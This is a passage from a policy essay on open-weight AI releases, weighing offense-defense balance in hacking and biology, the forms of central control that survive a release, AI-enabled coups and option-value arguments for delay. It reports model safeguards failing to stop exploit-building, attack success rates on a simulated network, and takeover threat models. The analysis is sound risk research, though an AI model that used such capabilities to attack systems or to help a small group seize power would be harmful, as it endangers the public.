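The fifth premise of the argument is about the long run, often called technological maturity, when attackers and defenders both have tools about as good as they will ever be. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly have the advantage in software if they could then find most of their flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers gain first and defenders later. If attackers gain from models like GLM-5.3 over the next year or two, that would fit this forecast, but it would fit equally well with a future in which attackers keep gaining. Nobody can tell from the early gains when the attackers' advantage will peak, or whether it will. Three months without a catastrophe don't settle the matter either, because the next model might be better at attacking, and defenders might also be about to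 catch up.

Chrome's resistance to GLM-5.3 is a small sign in the defenders' favor, but it comes from one model and one research budget. It would be more useful to check the same program with successively better models. If each found fewer flaws than the last, that would suggest defenders can eventually find nearly all of them. It would also help to know how often different models find the same flaws, and whether fixes are reaching users before attacks do.

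Defenders can also check a program before they release it, so an attacker may never see the flaws they find. This advantage should grow with better tools. But checking before release won't help a hospital whose scanners run software that nobody updates, or stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Garfinkel and Dafoe left it to future research to study attacks that work by deceiving people.

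A column in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. It calls the effort to keep such models from criminals unwinnable and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies. That is sensible advice if software eventually favors defenders. If it doesn't, better security would still reduce the damage but might never be enough.

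### Why biology may be different

A clear victory for defenders in software would not show that they can win against engineered diseases. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyze attacks with pathogens, but their conditions look much harder to meet there. A company that finds a flaw in its software can remove it from millions of computers. After scientists discover that a virus could cause a pandemic, someone still has to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to people one at a time. This may not work at all for some viruses, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there was still no vaccine against HIV.

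Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the same concern in July on Anthropic's website, in a reply to an industry letter supporting open weights. He worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defense would take several years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Companies had the first vaccines ready within a year, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Amodei wanted developers to test models before release to find out whether biology favors attackers, which he did not claim to know.

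Unlike hackers, biological attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they can't cheaply repeat a failed experiment hundreds of times, as a model can when it searches for a software flaw. Some defenses, such as masks, better ventilation and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, work even against diseases that nobody has identified yet. If governments put enough of these in place in advance, defenders might do much better than the slow pace of vaccination suggests.

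Judgments about biological risk will be harder to check than judgments about cyber risk. Epoch AI could attack a real browser on its own computers, report what it found and see the flaw fixed. Nobody can safely do the same with a pandemic virus, so developers have to judge the danger from written questions and simulated laboratory problems, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they judge it wrongly, the weights will already be public when somebody finds out.

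## Which forms of centralized security survive a release

Whether an open release rules out centralized security depends on what the central body controls. A company that refuses dangerous requests has to keep its model on its own computers, but a police force that watches everyone who might build a weapon doesn't need to keep any model secret. The argument's third and fourth premises, that centralized security depends on containment and that an open release therefore rules it out, are true of the company but not of the police force.

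### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case that some technologies would call for very strong central control. It starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one.

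Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery themselves.

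Governments could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but bits of glass would have remained everywhere. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, Bostrom expects governments would have turned to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation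 as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

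Ordinary policing would not be enough in the "easy nukes" world, because it mostly works by catching people afterward and deterring others. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. If N people attempt an attack and the police stop a fraction r of them beforehand, the number who succeed is

N × (1 − r)

If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people attempted an attack, there would be 8,000 attackers. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would let eight succeed, and at 99.99% about one would. This is why Bostrom thinks such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to catch them while they are still preparing. He thinks it would also need global governance, because a state that failed to police its own people could endanger everyone else, and because some weapons might tempt states to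 strike first.

At the end of the thought experiment, everyone knows how to make the bomb and a central authority is still trying to protect people, though this requires terrible sacrifices. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. The third premise is therefore false for at least some kinds of centralized security, although it may be true of the kinds people would willingly live under.

### Developers who screen their users

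The mildest form of central control is customer screening, which developers of closed models already do. After an open release, the developer can still screen customers of its own service, but an attacker can use the released model without becoming a customer.

How much protection a release removes depends on how well the screening worked. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack networks. Publishing the weights therefore removed little protection, but it also removed Moonshot's chance to improve the screening later. The loss would be larger for a model that had reliably refused such requests.

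### A leading group that keeps stronger models for defense

A company or government could let everyone have last year's models and use this year's to protect the public. Anthropic did something like this when it gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. This approach survives the release of a weaker model because the company or government still has its stronger one. It requires a lead over everyone else, enough security to prevent theft, and a way to turn that lead into protection.

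But a stronger model doesn't always give the group as much of an advantage as test scores suggest. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, the two best closed models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 managed it once in ten. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

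1 − 0.9ⁿ

If one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 61% over nine attempts and 72% over twelve, which is about what the best closed models achieve in one attempt. These figures hold only if nobody notices the failures, and real companies have defenders who might. The one-in-ten rate is also a very rough estimate. Still, an attacker who can afford to repeat a cheap attack can make up for a weaker model, at least on a poorly guarded network.

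The lead also matters less once an open model is good enough to carry out a particular attack, which has recently taken only months. After that, the group's newer model helps only if it can block that attack. It might find and fix a software flaw before an attacker uses it. It would help much less against an engineered virus, because vaccinating the world would still take a long time. Holding back the best models is therefore a better long-term defense against hacking than against biological attacks.

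### Control of chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan based partly on chips. They expect the superpowers to deter each other and argue that all countries share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Their plan for doing so borrows from how governments limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The nonproliferation plan has three parts. Governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and using chips that can report their location. States would ensure that the weights of the most advanced models were well protected against theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, as some DNA suppliers do by screening orders. An open release defeats the second and third parts for the released model, so the plan would then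 depend on tracking chips.

Kembery explains that chips suit centralized security because very few companies make them and governments can find them, count them and deny them to people. Before a release, an attacker who wants a frontier model of their own has to steal or train one. Training takes an enormous number of chips in large data centers that are hard to hide. After a release, the attacker only needs enough chips to run the model.

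Running a model with about three trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's latest, still takes a lot of hardware. At one byte each, the parameters take up 3,000 gigabytes, which would fill 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 19 chips. Data-center servers usually hold eight chips, so the model would need five servers, or three if compressed. At $2 an hour per chip, the price Presser mentioned in 2023, five servers would cost $80 an hour, or about $13,400 for a week. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough.

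Few people have five such servers at home, but a small company or a criminal gang could afford to rent them. Cloud companies could deter some attackers by checking who their customers are. But thousands of ordinary businesses rent this much computing, so an attacker renting it would stand out far less than one trying to train a frontier model. People can also avoid the large cloud companies. Kembery describes Akash, a marketplace where chip owners rent out spare capacity, which offered only 85 high-end chips in 2024. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold two copies of a model that size, though chips in different places work together slowly.

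The hardware requirement will probably keep falling. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *d/acc* (2025) that a laptop will likely be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. To fit a model as good as today's three-trillion-parameter ones on a laptop with 100 gigabytes of memory, developers would have to cut the memory it needs by a factor of 30, or roughly halve it every year for five years. Such progress is plausible, since Kembery's examples from 2024 include small Microsoft models that matched rivals about twice their size. An open release also makes it easier, because anyone can compress the published weights or use the model's answers to train a smaller one.

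Despite his forecast, Buterin wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a component that stopped it from running unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army.

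Buterin's proposed hardware pause could still do some good after a release. Suppose criminals can get hold of 4,000 chips, enough to run 100 copies of a three-trillion-parameter model on 40 chips each. A 99% cut in their computing power would leave them with one copy. That would badly hurt a gang attacking thousands of networks at once, but one copy is enough for someone who wants help making a pathogen. Buterin excludes consumer hardware because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops, so the pause also wouldn't stop anyone from running a dangerous model small enough for a laptop.

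Chip controls may therefore do the most good before a release, by limiting who can train a dangerous model. Amodei argues on Anthropic's website that not selling powerful chips to China hampers the training of models beyond the reach of American law, though he gives this as a secondary reason for withholding them. After the weights are published, chip controls can still limit how many copies attackers run, but how long that limit lasts depends on how quickly capable models get smaller.

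### Control of physical ingredients

Someone who learns how to make a virus from a downloaded model still needs the DNA. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, and that the public should not be able to buy machines for making it at home. Customers would then need one of these companies to approve their order. Restricting materials has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, where the scarce material has been harder to get than the basic knowledge.

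The protection depends on how well DNA suppliers check orders. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin wrote that somebody could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days. The checks have to cover every country, because a customer refused by one company can try a supplier abroad. DNA-making machines small enough for a laboratory bench are another gap, and governments will find it hard to regulate their safety features.

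An open release leaves controls such as the screening of DNA orders in place, but they have to stop a larger share of attempts to provide the same protection. Suppose 100 people in the world want to make a dangerous virus and have the skill to try, and DNA companies stop 99% of them, so one gets through. If an open model gives the skill to another 900 people who want to make one, ten get through, and the companies would have to stop 99.9% to bring the number back to one. A good model might also help people disguise their orders.

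Controls on ingredients do not prevent hacking, which requires only a computer and an internet connection. They would also fail against a weapon made from things everybody owns, which is why Bostrom chose glass and batteries for his example.

### Surveillance of people

If everyone has the knowledge and the ingredients, a central authority can still watch what people do. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in every direction. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of the world's income.

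Bostrom says little about the dangers of a surveillance system like the freedom tag because he considers them well known, and he doesn't want readers to take his silence to mean the objections are weak. Buterin replies that the central authority is often itself a source of risk. His examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments had funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the disease spreads through the air.

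An open release does not prevent surveillance, and could make it easier. Governments can download models too, so a state can search footage for the organizers of a protest without relying on a provider that might refuse. But open models also give the state more places to monitor. It can ask a closed model's provider for records of a suspect's conversations, but if the suspect runs a model at home, the police have to get into the computer or the room.

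### What a release takes away

| Form of central control | What it depends on | What an open release does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers screen users | Requests that pass through the developer's computers | Ends it for that model |
| A leading group keeps stronger models for defense | A lead that defenders can turn into protection | Weakens it as open models become good enough for particular attacks |
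| Governments control chips | Dangerous uses that need many chips | Removes the need to train the model, and weakens control further as good models shrink |
| Suppliers control physical ingredients | Scarce ingredients and good checks in every country | Leaves it standing, with more people to stop |
| States watch people | Surveillance and police who can act in time | Leaves it standing, but may make it more intrusive |

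The third premise is correct about screening and wrong about physical ingredients and surveillance. It becomes more accurate over time for the other two forms. The fourth premise is too strong, because a release removes only some forms of centralized security.

An open release first removes screening, the least intrusive form of centralized security. Screening affects only the people who use a particular model, most of whom never notice it, while a freedom tag affects everyone all day. Supporters of the argument could therefore make the more modest claim that open releases rule out the centralized security that a free society could accept.

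The argument that open-weight releases rule out centralized security is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Checks on DNA orders inconvenience few laboratories and would remain possible however many open models were released. Hacking requires no comparable physical input except chips. If attackers had a lasting advantage in hacking and good models could run on a laptop, a central body would have few options besides patching software and watching people.

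### How openness could lead to harsher control

Open-weight releases could lead to concentrated power if the capabilities they spread turn out to be very dangerous, even though some people support open weights because they fear that outcome.

The essay on offense-dominant weapons argues that when nobody can defend against a weapon, only the threat of retaliation restrains the people who have it, and that this threat breaks down as more people get the weapon. The essay calls for a few powers to control AI of this kind before it spreads. Once the AI has spread, a government that follows the same reasoning has to control the people who might use it.

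Frightened voters might well support this. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly back imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if that prevented another attack. He thinks states could be scared into a crash program to build universal surveillance. Buterin shares part of this worry, although he generally distrusts central control. In *d/acc*, he criticizes people who want to decentralize AI without caring about defense. He argues that a world that favors attackers is constantly at risk of either catastrophe or somebody setting themselves up as everyone's permanent protector.

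Once a model's weights are public, a government that could have relied on a few companies to refuse dangerous requests may decide that it has to monitor the whole population. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends open weights as a protection against tyranny.

Extreme measures aren't inevitable, however. Bostrom expects them to win support when the danger is obvious, but he thinks the will to act may never appear without spectacular warnings. Governments have tolerated ransomware for years without installing cameras in people's homes. They could also respond with milder measures, such as stricter checks on DNA orders or a ban on new open releases.

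Closed models could also lead to harsh centralization without any disaster. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin points out that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. He fears that the same kind of automation could let an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a country. Past dictators had to rely on thousands of officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, and AI could do much of their work. A government and its favored companies might not need a frightened public to hand them more power if they alone had the best models.

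Many of Buterin's readers seem to dislike both outcomes. In polls on three platforms, he asked whether a technology too dangerous to be free for anyone to use should be monopolized by one body or delayed by ten years. An overwhelming majority preferred the delay, whichever monopolist he proposed. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls probably distrust central authority more than most, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

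Someone who wants to avoid harsh central power therefore has to weigh the risk that open models cause a disaster and the public demands surveillance against the risk that whoever controls the closed models abuses them. Which risk is greater depends mostly on whether defenders can cope with attackers who use open models, because the public has much less reason to demand surveillance if defenders can cope.

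### What a pluralistic order needs besides models

An open release gives many people a capability, but pluralistic security also requires that they can use it to defend themselves. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* observes that advanced AI is mostly neutral between attack and defense, since people can use the same system for either. A hospital that downloads an open model still needs servers to run it on, somebody to check the flaws it finds, and vendors who will fix them. A criminal gang can start using the model right away, so if the hospital never gets these things, the release mostly helps attackers.

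Buterin has the best-known proposal for supplying what is missing, which he named d/acc in 2023. He wants people to develop technologies that make defense easier, and to choose ones that don't give a central authority more power. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential (speeding up some technologies more than others).

He thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its regions and decides major questions by referendum, and he partly credits its mountains for the country's survival. Most countries can't rely on mountains, so he looks for technologies that would make them similarly easy to defend.

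For physical safety, he favors infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, partly because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from disrupted supplies. For computers, he wants better-protected operating systems, security chips inside phones, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. He also wants tools that help people judge what is true, such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to Twitter posts when users from across the political spectrum approve the corrections.

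His plans for biology are the most relevant to open weights, because defenders seem to be in the worst position there. He would clean indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, watch sewage for new diseases, and publish vaccine designs so that people everywhere could make them. The goal is to make vaccines or other protection widely available within a month of a pandemic's start. The 2025 essay describes a hypothetical outbreak in 2042, when buildings already filter their air and people carry pocket testers that beep when the virus is present. When the tester beeps, about 60% of people put on a mask, and they stay home if they test positive. These measures are enough to end the outbreak in two months.

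These defenses would also weaken the demand for surveillance. Buterin argues that a more secure internet would give governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and that faster vaccines would give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease. If he is right, the best protection against the freedom tag is to make most attacks fail.

Private companies have little reason to provide enough clean air in a station, because it protects everyone who passes through, including people who didn't pay for it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, makes this point about safety in general and adds that Buterin doesn't specify how markets would have to change. Buterin's second essay offers some answers. One is to make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every power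 company and laboratory a reason to improve its security. Another is a funding system in which jurors compare a small random sample of projects, and competing AI models use the jurors' judgments to estimate the value of the rest.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. People in AI safety made the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. They told him that defensive technology would be a fine plan if the world had 50 years before very powerful AI, but that it might have only a few. He responded with the legal rules and the emergency pause on chips, though he admits that both have gaps and would only give the world more time. So even the leading advocate of decentralized defense would keep one form of central control in reserve, which several bodies would have to agree to use.

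### The objection that defense can backfire

Buterin's approach assumes that technologies which help defenders generally make the world safer. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that each pair of opponents and each objective has a different offense-defense balance, and that improving one balance can make another worse.

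The essay measures the balance as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of defending against it, so a number above one favors the defender. In its example of two rival countries, the balance is 3 when Countryland attacks Nationplace, but 1/6 when Nationplace attacks, because Countryland is badly exposed. Since either country might strike first, the essay multiplies the two numbers and gets 1/2, which means that both have a reason to attack.

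Countryland then builds walls that raise its own number from 1/6 to 1. The product is now 3, and both countries are better off staying at home. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of biological weapons. It had never used them against Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls now remove that fear. If the balance between those two falls to 1/50, the average across both conflicts is

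√(3 × 1/50) ≈ 0.24

or about one to four in the attackers' favor. The author used a geometric mean and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to combine the numbers. The numbers are also invented, so the example proves only that a purely defensive measure *can* make a war more likely. The essay gives missile defense as a real technology that can be very destabilizing.

The objection is strongest when the opponents are states, which can attack as well as defend. It is weaker when the opponent is a lone terrorist with a virus, because everyone agrees who the defender is. The author accepts that some defensive technology is very promising in such cases. Buterin's preference for open designs may also help. In the example, Stateground becomes dangerous because the walls protect it from its own weapon while Countryland's people remain vulnerable. If both countries had clean air and could make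 the same vaccine, the weapon would be less useful against either.

Under one proposal, people who worry about catastrophe would put more effort into political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and stop them reliably. Some of that work, such as getting every country to screen DNA orders, would be very hard for independent households, hospitals and companies, so a pluralistic order would probably need a few central bodies to do it.

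## Deciding before the offense-defense balance is known

The argument's fifth premise is that open releases rule out central protection before anyone knows whether attackers or defenders will have the long-run advantage. Nobody does know yet, since GLM-5.3 has provided a few months of evidence about hacking and there is much less about biology. But people often take irreversible steps without knowing the outcome, and some turn out well. Uncertainty is a reason to delay a release only if the delay leads to a better decision and does no lasting damage itself.

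### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government could clear a forest for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains plants that could become medicines. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits while biologists study the plants, it can still decide either way. Option value is what the government gains by keeping that choice open until it knows more. Economists often call it quasi-option value, because "option value" has a second meaning in environmental economics, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains.

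The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because the average leaves out the possibility of learning more before they choose.

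Waiting has this kind of value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to undo, and more information will arrive. The OECD chapter points out that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

### A worked example

A developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The numbers here are illustrative and not drawn from a real model. In the first period, a release does good worth 10, for example by helping researchers and hospitals. In the later period, its effect depends on the offense-defense balance. There is a 70% chance that defenders have the advantage, in which case the release does good worth another 10, and a 30% chance that attackers do, in which case it causes a loss of 40. The developer knows which side has the advantage by the start of the later period.

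| Choice | First period | Later, if defenders have the advantage (70%) | Later, if attackers do (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | +10 | −40 | 5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is better than releasing now, worth 10 + 7 − 12 = 5, or never releasing. By waiting, the developer gives up the first 10 but avoids a 30% chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 12. A developer who compared releasing now only with never releasing would publish the model.

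If the developer could recall the weights, it would release them now and withdraw them if attackers turned out to have the advantage. That would be worth 10 + 7 = 17. A company that offers a closed model through its own service is in roughly this position, although its customers don't get everything open weights would give them.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes option value as a tax on the irreversible step. Someone who ignores the chance to learn values holding back at zero. In this example holding back is worth 7, so the tax is 7, which is more than the release's expected value of 5.

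An irreversible step can still be worth taking despite the tax, and Arrow and Fisher never said otherwise. If the first period's benefit were 13 instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 8, making it better than waiting. With the original benefit of 10, releasing now would also be better if the chance that attackers have the advantage were below 25%.

Small changes in the estimates can therefore change whether releasing now or waiting is better. If the possible loss were 30 instead of 40, releasing now would be worth 8 and waiting would still be worth 7. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI models. People who disagree about a release probably disagree more about how bad the worst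 outcome would be than about the value of waiting.

### How waiting can lose

Waiting can also do permanent harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a small group gains lasting control over the best AI while developers hold back their weights, and that this would be a loss of 30. Waiting is then worth 7 − 3 = 4, which is less than the 5 from releasing now.

It can also fail because somebody else publishes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival releases a comparable model in the second period, whatever anyone has learned by then. The world would get the later effects of a release anyway, and these are worth 7 − 12 = −5 on average. Waiting is then worth

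0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2.6

The developer has given up the good it could have done in the first period and usually hasn't prevented the harm. With these numbers, waiting is no longer the best choice if the chance of a rival's release is above one in six.

This result depends on the first period being entirely beneficial, but an early release might also help attackers before defenders were ready. If that reduced the first period's benefit from 10 to 2, releasing now would be worth −3, and waiting would be slightly better even with the same rival.

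*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. If that is right, a developer that waits to release its weights may also learn less than it hoped, because the people it most needs to watch will be using other models.

### Whether staying closed can also be irreversible

Climate policy poses a similar problem. The OECD chapter notes that a government that delays action avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that warming may also be irreversible. So the chance to learn more by waiting doesn't automatically favor delay.

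Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made this kind of argument about AI in July 2023. A group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, had proposed safety standards for the most capable models, possibly enforced through licenses. Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the effects of such rules might be impossible to undo.

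Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a narrow service built on the model. But employees of the company that owns the model still have full access to it. They can study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. People who want power then have a strong reason to steal the model, or to get jobs at the company or the agency that supervises it.

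He concluded that society should "preserve optionality" rather than commit to a single path. Opponents of open release use the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion, so it can't settle the dispute, and people have to ask which mistake would be harder to correct.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether a decision's effects would fade by themselves and whether people could reverse them if they tried. By that standard, a licensing law looks easier to reverse than an open-weight release, because a legislature can repeal it. Howard replies that bad rules can survive for decades if somebody profits from them. He quotes a comparison with leaded gasoline, which stayed in use long after less harmful solutions existed. Decades of bad policy would do great harm, but a country could still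 end it.

A dictatorship established with AI, though, could be as permanent as a release of weights. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a few executives or officials could take over a country if they had exclusive access to AI that is better than top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Those people could then stay in power indefinitely by having AI continue to pursue their goals.

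So the 10% risk in the example isn't absurd, but it isn't fixed either. Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could make the risk of such coups very low if work on them starts early enough.

### Do open weights prevent concentration?

The worry about concentrated power favors a release only to the extent that the release would reduce that danger. Suppose that publishing the weights reduces the chance of a lasting takeover from 10% to 7%. Releasing now is worth 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 and waiting is worth 4, so waiting is again better. With these numbers, the release would have to lower the chance to about 3% to be worth as much as waiting.

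Open weights may not be able to do this much, for several reasons. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined what would happen if AI developers published their source code and research as soon as they could. If everybody has the same methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Published weights should have a similar effect, since a large company can run far more copies of an open model than a university can.

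Bostrom saw some advantage in openness. Computing power is fairly widely spread and governments can exert some control over it, while a crucial discovery might belong to a single laboratory. Openness could therefore give existing governments, elites and ordinary people influence in proportion to their current wealth and power. Some people may prefer that to rule by whichever company has a lucky breakthrough, but it would preserve today's inequalities. He also wrote that openness would help a small group if enough hardware already existed and only one final insight was missing, because anybody who added that insight to the shared research could win.

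Recent supporters of openness acknowledge the hardware problem. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and that computing power on that scale is increasingly scarce. Brooks, who warns of a "digital feudalism" in which businesses must rent AI from a few firms, accepts that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build the best open models. Those firms might share the models only for a while. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft industry letter whose signatories include Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, which they would need less if weights alone were enough.

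Open weights still do a lot to limit ordinary market power, since a ministry with its own copy of a good model doesn't have to accept a supplier's price increase. But that gives little reason to expect open weights to stop a coup, because the plotters would probably use an unpublished model.

Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. Open models trail the best closed ones by another few months, so for now the public gets a somewhat weaker version of much the same thing. That could change if AI takes over AI research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. They compare that to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Someone with a four-month-old open model would then struggle to resist someone with the newest model.

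Open weights could even help coup plotters. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, another forum post, argues that once open models can hack as well as Mythos, a small group will find it easier to disrupt important infrastructure at an opportune moment, and so would not need overwhelming force.

For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share most capabilities widely, including most of those that help with strategy, but to give the dangerous ones to several trusted parties. These would include auditors, government testing institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and more than one of them would monitor how anyone uses the model. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems and only later to others. If such sharing cut the risk in the example from 10% to 3%, waiting would be worth 6.1, more than an immediate release.

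This plan fails if insiders stop honoring it. Konwinski objects that good intentions are not a system of government, and Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. Nobody can take back published weights, so in this respect a release protects the public better than a promise of shared access.

### Irreversibility as a promise

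Some supporters of openness therefore want it to be hard to undo. Bostrom explains why with the example of a developer that publishes its work now but plans to stop when AI becomes dangerous. This plan seems to avoid the long-term drawbacks of openness, but it isn't a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI, because the developer can stop publishing at any time. A credible commitment could make the race safer, since a company that expects to benefit even if it loses has less reason to neglect safety to win.

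*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, rejects precommitment. It argues that developers should weigh the risks and benefits of each release because they can't undo it, and that publishing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

Releasing weights is a poor way to make Bostrom's kind of promise. It permanently gives away one model, with whatever risks that model carries, but the company can still keep the next one private. Bostrom mentions arrangements that would do more to align rivals' interests without publishing anything dangerous, such as owning shares in each other's companies or doing joint research.

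He also gives a reason to keep the ability to stop. Suppose a developer has built a very advanced AI and needs six more months to make sure it can control it. If earlier releases have kept several competitors close behind, the developer may not be able to take those months without losing its lead to somebody less careful.

Bostrom distinguishes the danger that a small group captures the future from the question of whether the world has a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be democratic. Openness makes both capture by a small group and a singleton less likely. That would be good if defenders eventually have the advantage, but bad if people can ever make a weapon like the easy nuclear bomb in his later thought experiment.

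Bostrom tentatively judged that openness is mostly beneficial in the short term, but that its political effects appear negative for someone mainly concerned with existential risk. His view of the political effects depends heavily on how likely such a weapon is, which is part of what a developer would hope to learn by waiting.

### Whether the answer can arrive in time

In the worked example, the developer learns the truth for certain. Suppose instead that it gets an answer which is correct with probability *a*, and publishes if the answer is that defenders have the advantage. Waiting is then worth

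7a − 12(1 − a)

If the answer is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5.1, barely more than releasing now. At 80%, waiting is worth only 3.2. The developer would therefore need a very reliable answer, and no test is nearly that reliable about the long run.

There isn't much time to learn the offense-defense balance. Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Three years later, anyone can download a model that builds working attacks on a web browser. Competitors also catch up within months, while it could take years to find out whether attackers or defenders have the lasting advantage in software.

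What people learn may also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this for developers who are deciding when to pause for safety research. Safety knowledge S changes according to

dS/dt = σ(F) y(s) − d (dF/dt) S

where F is the capability of the best models and s is the share of effort that goes to safety. The first term is new knowledge, and σ(F) allows research to become more productive as models improve. The second is old knowledge losing its value, which happens faster when capability rises faster. If knowledge keeps its value and research doesn't get more productive, the developer should learn first. If not, a later pause may teach it more, although the world is less well protected until then. A finding that defenders can cope with GLM-5.3 is similarly useful for the next few months and may say little about a model from 2028.

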